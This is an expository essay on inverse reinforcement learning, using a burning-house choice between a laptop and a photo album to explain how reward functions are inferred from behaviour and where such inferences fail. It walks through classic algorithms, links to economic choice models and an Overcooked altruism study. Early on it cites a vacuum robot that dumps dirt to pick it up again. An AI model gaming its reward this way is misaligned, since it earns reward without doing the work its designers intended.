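# Learning human values from observed behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and the ambiguity of choices made in emergencies

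## Choices, values and reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning that tries to work out what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer states the goal as a numerical reward, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach robots. Some researchers hope that AI systems could learn human values in the same way.

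For example, the resident of a burning house might be able to reach a laptop near the door and a photo album upstairs. If the resident comes out with only the laptop, an observer trying to learn what the resident values may conclude that the laptop matters more than the album. But the laptop was also closer, and a person who treasured the album most might still have left it upstairs.

### Why infer values instead of writing them down

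It is harder than it looks for an observer to wait and ask people what they care about, or for a designer to write out a list. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a complaint from robotics that the theory of reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Obvious choices of reward often go wrong. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for every bit of dirt it picks up, the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again.

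A reward function is harder to write when it has to weigh several aims against each other. A driver wants to arrive soon, keep a safe distance and avoid needless lane changes, and can usually do all of this without being able to say how much delay a metre of extra distance is worth. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed inferring the weights on such aims from a demonstration instead, and gave driving as an example of a task where an explicit reward might be difficult to write.

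The same problem is worse for moral and personal values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people weigh values differently, that it is hard to define a word like "safety" computationally for a particular setting, and that methods based on value surveys need too much human supervision to scale. Behaviour, by contrast, is plentiful. Acting also requires a person to give something up, which answering a questionnaire usually does not.

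The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under its present name in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In his formulation, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must then determine the reward that the agent is optimising. The observer of the burning house has much less information, having seen the resident in only one circumstance and having no record of the smoke and heat that the resident met inside. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms and warned that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

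Economists already had a similar idea, called revealed preference, in which an observer learns what people prefer from what they choose. A branch of econometrics called dynamic discrete choice had been applying this idea to sequences of decisions since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust show that the equations of dynamic discrete choice are nearly the same as those of a leading family of IRL methods.

### The burning house as a Markov decision process

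Both fields describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone acting repeatedly in an uncertain world. The definitions below follow *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a theoretical study of when rewards can be successfully inferred from behaviour.

A *state* $s$ describes everything that matters at one moment. For the resident, it includes where they are standing, what they are holding, and how far the fire has spread. An *action* $a$ is something the resident can do next, such as picking up the laptop, climbing the stairs, picking up the album, or leaving.

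The *transition model* $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. Climbing the stairs will probably take the resident to the upper floor, but it may also take them to a state in which smoke has cut off the way down. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The state must therefore include how long the staircase has been burning if that makes a difference. The distribution $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.

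The *reward function* $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each step to represent what the resident wants. It might give a high number for getting outside with the album, a different number for getting outside with the laptop, and a very low one for being trapped. Many authors use a simpler reward that depends only on the state and the action, which they can always obtain by averaging $R$ over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate caution that this simpler reward is equivalent to $R$ only for one particular transition model. For example, the averaged reward for climbing the stairs includes the odds of getting trapped in this fire, so it would be wrong for a house with a stone staircase.

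The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so the total for a whole course of events is

$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

The discount factor matters especially for the album if most of its value comes from looking through it in later years. A resident with a low $\gamma$ may leave it behind even though they would value it greatly in those years.

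A *policy* $\pi$ gives the resident's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. This includes states that never occur, such as those the resident would have faced if the fire had started upstairs. The observer sees only a *trajectory*, one sequence of states and actions, and a single fire supplies a single trajectory. Much of the theory assumes that the observer knows the entire policy, which makes its negative results stronger and its positive results harder to apply to a real fire.

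The policy in these models also stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper, notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect humans makes the same assumption. It fits poorly with someone in their first house fire, who is presumably still learning how to respond.

Two more quantities tie these parts together. The *value of a state* under a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the discounted reward the resident can expect from $s$ onwards when following $\pi$. The *value of an action*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is what the resident can expect after taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. For a resident who always acts as well as possible, the two satisfy

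$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{*}(s')\bigr], \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_a Q^{*}(s,a).$$

These are forms of the Bellman equation, and they have exactly one solution. Reading them backwards from the end of the story shows how they work. Standing outside with the album is worth the reward that the reward function assigns to it. Standing upstairs with the album is worth that amount, discounted and multiplied by the chance of getting out, plus the corresponding term for not getting out. Standing at the foot of the stairs is worth the value of the better option, going up or leaving. Climbing can therefore have a high value even though the climb itself brings only heat, but it loses that value once getting out becomes unlikely.

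An *optimal policy* takes only actions with the highest $Q^{*}$ in each state. At least one always exists, and there are several when actions tie. A policy can also earn the highest possible total from the starting state while choosing an absurd action in a state it never reaches, because that action never affects the total. An observer who watches the resident walk out of the front door therefore learns nothing about what the resident would have done at the top of the stairs.

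In IRL, the observer does not know this model's reward function $R$. The observer knows the states and actions, may or may not know $\tau$, $\mu_0$ and $\gamma$, and uses the resident's behaviour to look for a reward function close to the true one. This also requires a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the resident's policy depends on the reward function. The simplest assumption is that the resident acts optimally, and others allow for mistakes.

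### Choice, preference, reward and value

Everyday language slides from "she took the laptop" to "she values the laptop" in one step. At least three distinctions lie between the two.

A *choice* is an event. The resident took the laptop that night, in that smoke, and a camera could have recorded it.

A *preference* is a standing disposition to choose one option over another. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the economist's version as essentially a function that takes the state of the person and the world as input and outputs a decision. The function is treated as a black box, so economists can model behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. However, an observer can easily mistake which options the preference is between. The resident had to choose between saving a laptop at little risk and saving an album at some risk of never getting out. We cannot infer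 from a preference for the first option which object the resident would keep if both lay side by side on the hall table.

A *reward function* separates what the resident wants from what the resident can get. The same reward function can lead the resident to take the laptop when the stairs are burning and the album when they are clear. The main attraction of inferring a reward function is that it can be used to predict choices in situations nobody has observed. It is still a modelling device, however, and Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier work with examples of natural preference structures that no reward function can express.

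The word "value" is also confusing here, because $V$ and $Q$ are forecasts of future reward. In that technical sense, the staircase has a high value to someone who wants the album, even though the staircase is not one of that person's values.

A *value the person would endorse* is one they would stand by on reflection. Sotala gives two cases in which people's behaviour differs from what they endorse. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and taking the drug reveals only the first desire. The second case comes from a test of self-control called Less Is More. A child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and one holding two, and then receives the other tray. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five treats although they understand the rule. An observer who knew the rule and assumed that the children chose what they wanted would conclude that they prefer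 fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children would reject this description, though the researchers who ran the test did not report how they reacted to receiving the smaller tray. A resident who grabs the laptop because they always take it when leaving home, and then mourns the album for years, is in a comparable position.

A record of preferences also leaves out the reasons for them. Sotala uses the example of American property law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court limited that right, and hardly anyone felt that landowners had lost something important. Someone who knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have predicted this. Similarly, an observer who learns that the resident prefers the album cannot tell whether the resident would still prefer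 it if its photographs had been scanned.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to bring values in this fuller sense into the mathematics. They give each value its own reward function and describe a person by the weights on them:

$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n$$

For the resident, $R_1$ might score how well a step protects keepsakes, $R_2$ how well it protects their livelihood and $R_3$ how well it protects their own safety. The method learns both the scores and the weights, and the researchers tested it on simulations of firefighting and of route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The result is easier to interpret than a single column of numbers. However, the researchers choose the list of values. The method also assumes that agents are guided primarily by their values, which can be built into simulated agents but may not be true of a frightened person with seconds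 to decide.

### Two uses of an inferred reward

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes. If an engineer is using IRL to copy skilled behaviour, the inferred reward doesn't have to match anything the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps the engineer copy the behaviour. If the aim is to understand someone's motives, the reward has to represent them as faithfully as possible.

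Abbeel and Ng give the clearest example of copying. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to other cars, and prove that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward. The algorithm may never recover that reward, but it can copy the expert well without the right weights, because two drivers who accumulate the same amount of every feature earn the same total whatever the weights are. According to Rawat and Rust, engineers at Google Maps used such methods on a large scale, fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improving the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. These recommendations can be useful to travellers even if the parameters do not describe why earlier drivers took those routes.

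Suppose the observer concludes from the fire that the resident cares more for the laptop, and tells a household robot so. Months later a pipe bursts, both objects are within easy reach, and the robot rescues the laptop while the album soaks. The same inference would have done no harm in a program that only imitated how people leave burning houses.

The harm in this case comes from using the learned reward in a new setting. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity of the reward is unproblematic as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but that this guarantee does not hold in a new one. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic and then fails on country roads. People who study the resident's choices in a fire almost always want to learn what those choices might reveal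 about the rest of the resident's life, rather than to predict behaviour in another fire in the same house. Every such inference therefore transfers the reward to new circumstances.

There are two gaps between what the observer outside the house sees and what the resident values. The first is between behaviour and reward. Several reward functions can produce the same actions, and the observer has to assume something about how the resident decides, but a full account of how people decide would, as Skalse and Abate remark, settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The second gap is between reward and values. Even a reward function that perfectly predicted what the resident would do in every fire and flood could still describe habits and cravings that the resident would rather not have.

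## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

An IRL method needs a test of whether a candidate reward function fits the observed behaviour. Because many candidates usually pass, it also needs a rule for choosing among them. Researchers published four classic methods between 2000 and 2008, each of which changed the test, the rule or both. The original versions are now mostly of historical interest, but much current work builds on the last, maximum entropy IRL.

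### Linear inequalities and a margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally and, at first, that the observer knows the whole policy. If the reward depends only on the state and there are finitely many states, the reward function is just a list of numbers, $R$, with one entry per state. Call the action that the person takes in each state $a_1$. Let $P_{a_1}$ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, and $P_a$ the table under some other action $a$. Solving the Bellman equation for the value of every state under the observed policy gives

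$$V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to better states. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition in a few lines:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

This is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, with one inequality for each alternative action in each state. A house with 100 states and four actions has three alternatives in each state, which gives 300 inequalities.

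For example, suppose that the resident is standing at the foot of the stairs. Leaving with the laptop always works. Going up for the album works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the resident trapped. Ignoring discounting, a resident who leaves with the laptop must have a reward function that satisfies

$$R_{\text{laptop}} \ge 0.8\,R_{\text{album}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{trapped}}.$$

If the laptop is worth 1, the album can be worth up to 2.5 when being trapped is worth −5, and up to 13.75 when being trapped is worth −50. The observer can therefore infer an upper limit on the album's value, but that limit depends on the value of being trapped, which the observer doesn't know.

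A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies every inequality, because both sides are then zero. So does any other constant reward, since nothing the resident does then affects the total and every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw.

To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed action beats the next best one by the widest margin, added up over all states:

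$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Bigl[ Q^{\pi}(s,a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q^{\pi}(s,a) \Bigr] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The cap $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, favours reward functions that are zero in most states. Standard linear programming software can solve this problem quickly.

The reward function with the widest margin can be very odd, however. With a cap of 1 and no penalty, the widest margin in the staircase example comes from giving the laptop 1, the album −1 and being trapped −1, which describes a resident who dreads coming out with the album as much as being trapped in the fire. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the laptop gets 1 and everything else gets 0, so the resident no longer minds being trapped. Both reward functions explain what the resident did, but hardly anyone would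 believe either. Maximising the margin separates the observed action from the alternatives as sharply as possible, and there is no particular reason why human motives should do that.

Ng and Russell also gave a version for large state spaces, which describes states by their features, and another that works from sample trajectories. According to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), the original proposal was an important first step but not very practical.

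### Matching feature counts

In symbols, the weighted sum of features that Abbeel and Ng used as the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short list of numbers between 0 and 1 describing the state. For the resident, one feature could be 1 when the album is safely outside, another could be 1 when the laptop is, and a third could be 1 when the resident is trapped. The discounted total of each feature that a policy accumulates on average is its *feature expectation*,

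$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Bigr],$$

and the value of the policy is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Three numbers are therefore enough to work out how well any policy does under any weights, regardless of how many rooms the house has.

The algorithm begins with a collection containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until the widest margin is smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

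Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance follows from one line of algebra. If the feature expectations of the final policy are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, and the weights have length at most 1, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds for all such weights, so it holds for the true ones, whatever they are.

Abbeel and Ng also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate $\mu_E$. With $k$ features and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, the number is $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$. For three features, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this comes to about 287,000 fires. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one, but one fire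 is far fewer than the theory covers.

Inconsistent behaviour causes a further difficulty. Suppose a resident saved the album in seven of ten emergencies and the laptop in the other three, under the same conditions. An optimal resident would do this only if the two options were exactly tied. Abbeel and Ng's method can match the record by tossing a biased coin at the start of each emergency to choose between a policy that always saves the album and one that always saves the laptop. But the two policies are optimal for opposite reward weights, so it is unclear which weights describe the resident.

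### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a typical set of observations contains too little information to identify one reward function. They proposed giving each candidate a probability and updating these probabilities as evidence comes in. This requires a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before any observations, and a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed actions if that reward function were true.

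Their likelihood allows for mistakes. The person is more likely to take an action the higher its value is, according to

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

A person who chooses in this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after a formula of the same form in physics. The constant $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always taking the best action. Only differences in value matter, so a person choosing between options worth 102 and 101 behaves like one choosing between options worth 2 and 1. The formula also makes serious mistakes less likely than trivial ones. This seems sensible for many decisions, but people also make systematic errors that the formula does not describe.

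Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the *posterior*, the probability of each reward function after the observations:

$$P(R \mid \text{observations}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

To justify multiplying the likelihoods together, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect reward rather than exploring, and that the person's policy does not change over time.

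Suppose the album and the laptop are now equally easy to reach, and there is time to save only one. Under hypothesis 1, the album is worth 2 and the laptop 1. Hypothesis 2 reverses these values. The observer initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and sets $\beta = 1$.

If hypothesis 1 is true, the probability that the resident saves the album is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} \approx 0.73.$$

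If hypothesis 2 is true, it is 0.27. After the resident saves the album once, the posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.73.$$

The posterior equals the likelihood here only because the prior is even and the two likelihoods, 0.731 and 0.269, sum to 1. If the resident makes the same choice three times, the likelihoods become $0.731^3 = 0.391$ and $0.269^3 = 0.019$, and the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.95.

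These figures depend heavily on what the observer assumed at the outset. The following probabilities of hypothesis 1 all come from the same choices and the same even prior:

| Inverse temperature | After one album choice | After three album choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

An observer who thinks that people choose almost at random in a fire learns very little from three choices, while one who thinks that they choose with great care is nearly certain after a single choice. The result also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer had started 90 per cent confident that the resident preferred the laptop, three album choices would raise the probability of hypothesis 1 to only 0.69.

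The list of hypotheses has a similar effect. Suppose the observer adds a third hypothesis, that the two objects are worth the same to the resident, and gives all three the same prior probability. After three album choices, the probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.73 instead of 0.95. More observations cannot raise the probability of an explanation that isn't on the list, such as a habit of grabbing whatever is on the left.

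Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors for different kinds of problem. A uniform prior suits an observer who doesn't know what to expect, while a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems in which most states carry almost no reward. They prove that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The penalty in that older algorithm is therefore an assumption about which reward functions are likely.

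They also show that the posterior mean is the single estimate with the smallest expected squared error. After one choice of the album in the worked example, the mean reward is 1.73 for the album and 1.27 for the laptop. The most probable reward function assigns them 2 and 1, which hides how weak the evidence is.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random simulated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. The demonstrators were programs that acted imperfectly because they either had not finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This is encouraging evidence that the method works on moderately incompetent programs, but much weaker evidence that it works on people.

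The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. There are usually infinitely many candidate reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir explored them with a random walk called PolicyWalk. It must compute a new optimal policy whenever a step changes which actions are best. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that does a much simpler calculation at each step, scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous state spaces.

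### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Boltzmann-rational choice can also give equally good outcomes different probabilities when some actions lead to more options than others. Suppose a house has three equally good ways out, the front door and two upstairs windows. Standing in the hall, the resident has two actions, the door and the stairs, with equal $Q^*$. The formula gives each a probability of one half, so the resident uses the door half the time and each window a quarter of the time. The probabilities differ because of how the observer divided the escapes into steps.

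Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), avoided this by assigning probabilities to whole paths. If $f_\zeta$ is the total of each feature along a path $\zeta$, and chance plays no part in what happens, then

$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}$ over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, so each of the three escapes now has a probability of one third. A path with a higher reward is exponentially more likely than one with a lower reward.

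Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues require the model's average feature counts to match those of the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over paths meet this requirement, so the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The method is named after this rule. The selected distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the feature counts require, and the exponential formula above follows from maximising entropy under this requirement.

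Fitting the weights is also straightforward in principle. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract with the same title, give the direction in which to adjust them as the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid w)\, f_\zeta.$$

Here $L$ is the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations and $\tilde f$ is their average feature count. If people in the data rescue albums more often than the model predicts, the weight on albums goes up.

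For example, take the resident who saved the album in seven emergencies out of ten, and let $w$ be the extra reward for the album over the laptop. At $w = 0$ the model predicts that the resident will save the album half the time. The gradient is $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, so $w$ increases. It settles at $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, where the predicted rate matches the observed rate of 0.7. The model uses the inconsistency that was awkward for Abbeel and Ng's method to estimate how strongly the resident prefers the album.

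With data from only a single fire, the best-fitting weight is infinite. The observed frequency is 1 and the predicted frequency is always below 1, so the gradient never reaches zero. An analyst has to prevent this with a penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as a Bayesian prior.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers, who make thousands of comparable decisions on a known road map. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a partly completed trip.

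Early methods, including those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ziebart and colleagues, relied on weighted sums of features that researchers selected by hand. A weighted sum cannot represent the value of a photo album that matters only if nobody has copied the photographs, unless someone includes that combination as a feature. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn such combinations. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey other extensions, including methods for observers who see only part of the behaviour or do not know the transition model.

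### The same equations in economics

Dynamic discrete choice models in economics explain inconsistent behaviour differently. In these models, the person always takes the best action, but the reward for each action includes a private shock the observer cannot see. On one night the laptop's cable might be tangled round a table leg, and on another the resident might have been looking at the album an hour earlier. The observer sees only a person who sometimes saves one object and sometimes the other. Rawat and Rust explain that this reconciles the theory, in which optimal behaviour is normally not random, with data in which behaviour nearly always appears random.

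The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with suitable scaling this model and maximum entropy IRL have the same equations:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a) \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

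The first is called the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For two options worth 2 and 1, the maximum is 2 and the soft version is 2.31. In the economists' account, the extra 0.31 is the benefit of being able to choose the lower-valued option when the shocks favour it.

This also explains the result for the three escapes. If every escape is worth 0 and there is no discounting, being upstairs with two windows has a soft value of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The resident then goes upstairs with probability two thirds and uses each escape a third of the time, as in the calculation over whole paths.

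Kang points out that an observer cannot statistically distinguish the two accounts using only records of states and actions. If the resident saves the album 73 per cent of the time, the observer cannot tell whether the resident chooses partly at random or has a definite reason each time. The difference might matter a great deal for inferring the resident's values, since a private reason may be part of what the resident wants.

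Economists mostly use these models to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe work on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and then calculated how they would behave under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Such a prediction depends on the estimated preferences staying the same when the tax changes.

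### Classification and regression

Older methods in both fields require a lot of computation because they solve the entire decision problem anew for each candidate reward function they test. Rawat and Rust note that the computation in each round of policy iteration, a standard solution method, grows with the cube of the number of states. If six variables describe a fire and each can take ten values, there are a million states.

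*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to avoid the repeated solving by splitting the maximum entropy problem into two familiar tasks. The first is to estimate the policy, which is an ordinary classification problem in which a program learns to predict the person's action from the state.

An analyst who knows the policy $\pi$ can immediately write down one reward function that fits it, $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This function gives people a higher reward for whatever they do more often, so it fits any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. It does not explain why people act as they do, but it is a useful starting point because every other reward function that fits differs from it by a known kind of adjustment.

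To select one of these reward functions, the analyst adds a *normalisation*, an assumption that fixes some of the rewards in advance. A common one is that doing nothing has a reward of zero. The second task is to calculate the long-run value of the starting reward under a fixed reference rule, such as always doing nothing. Because the rule is fixed, the analyst doesn't have to search for the best action, and the calculation takes only a short series of regressions. A simple formula converts the result into the unique reward function that satisfies the normalisation.

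In the worked example, suppose that the resident saves the album 73 per cent of the time and that nothing happens afterwards. The starting rewards are $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ for the album and $\log 0.27 = -1.31$ for the laptop. If the analyst sets the laptop's reward to zero, the album's reward is 1, which is the difference between the original values of 2 and 1. The analyst has to assume the level because the data determine only the difference.

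To use this method, the observer must be able to estimate how often the person would take each action in each state, which is realistic for taxi drivers but not for someone who has been in one house fire. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also acknowledges that the formula returns a well-defined reward function even if the person decided in a quite different way from the model, in which case the result may not be the person's actual reward. For example, the formula would return a reward function for a resident who ran about at random, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the problem.

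In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review applications of inverse reinforcement learning to travel. They note that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of congestion, recording errors, or roads that were not really available. They find strong evidence for planning across whole road networks, but still limited evidence for predicting how people respond to actual interventions or for applying a learned reward to a new network.

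### Altruism inferred from a cooking game

Very few people have tried to use IRL to measure what would ordinarily count as a moral value. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) did so with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs work in adjoining kitchens. Each chef puts three onions in a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points, repeating this as many times as possible in 60 seconds. The left-hand chef is close to the onions, but the right-hand chef has a long walk to reach them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, which leaves less time for cooking.

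The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to share more. Each participant played three rounds, on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. The other chef was always a computer program, which the participants did not know. In rounds 1 and 3, the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, it gave onions to a randomly selected half of the participants and none to the others.

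In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per delivered soup and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$), but individuals varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. So it isn't clear how much of the gap reflects cultural background.

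Participants who received help in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as they had in round 1, while those who received none hardly changed. IRL normally assumes a fixed policy, so explaining this change would require new values or something missing from the state, such as a memory of having received help. The researchers trained their models on round 1 only.

From that round they extracted 2,958 short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the participant put it in the pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended with the onion on the bridge. They then applied maximum entropy deep IRL, in which a small neural network took 18 numbers describing the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef was holding an onion, and returned a reward. The researchers adjusted the network using the difference between the situations that participants visited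 and those that the model predicted. They trained four models, one each on the traces from Latino participants, the traces from White participants, the sharing traces and the non-sharing traces.

On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White model. The first figure is more than three times the second, but Latino participants shared only about 1.7 times as many onions per soup. The learned numbers therefore do not measure rates of sharing, and they do not show that one group is three times as altruistic as the other. Each model also uses a single reward function for a whole group, even though some members shared far more than others.

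The researchers then tested the learned rewards in six rearranged kitchens, some of which made sharing easier and some harder. The Latino model consistently gave sharing more weight, relative to cooking, than the White model did. This showed that the difference did not depend on the exact layout of the original kitchen.

The researchers also ran a more ambitious test with money instead of onions. A simulated agent received a regular salary, paid unpredictable expenses, and decided at each of 100 steps whether to keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" by hand, carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino values donated more often.

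A program that gets a higher reward when the other agent has money will tend to give more money away, whether or not the people it learned from would. The researchers did not ask any participants to play the donation game, though they say this would be a useful test. They cite a study in which Maasai men behaved differently in a standard trust game when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a description can change what people do in the same game, values learned from choices about onions may not apply to choices about money.

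The study also cannot establish why anyone shared, because the researchers recorded behaviour but not what participants believed or intended. A participant might have shared out of kindness, a sense that the kitchens were unfair, or a wish to stop the calls for help. Participants also received the same payment however many soups they delivered, and the researchers suggest that the difference between the groups might have changed if sharing had cost participants money.

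## What it means to protect something first

Participants who shared an onion in the cooking game lost a little time and no money. People in a burning house have far more to lose, which is one reason to think emergencies might reveal values better than games, surveys or ordinary days do.

### The case for emergency evidence

Boltzmann-rational people choose more reliably when more depends on the choice. At an inverse temperature of 1, the chance of picking the better of two options rises from 73 to 99.3 per cent when the difference in their values grows from 1 to 5. An observer therefore learns little from which of two mugs someone washes first, but more from which possession they choose to lose forever, because they have more reason to make that choice carefully. However, this assumes that the inverse temperature is the same in a fire as when washing mugs. If stress lowered it from 1 to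 0.2, the 99.3 per cent chance would fall back to 73 per cent.

Danger also forces people to make choices they can avoid in ordinary life. The resident may have kept the laptop and the album in the same house for ten years without ever having to give up one for the other, and keeping both is compatible with any ranking of the two. In a fire that leaves time to save only one, the resident has to choose between them.

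Emergencies also leave little time to think about how a choice will look, and few people inside a burning house do. If a visitor asks the resident which object matters more, however, the resident may name the album because that answer makes a better impression.

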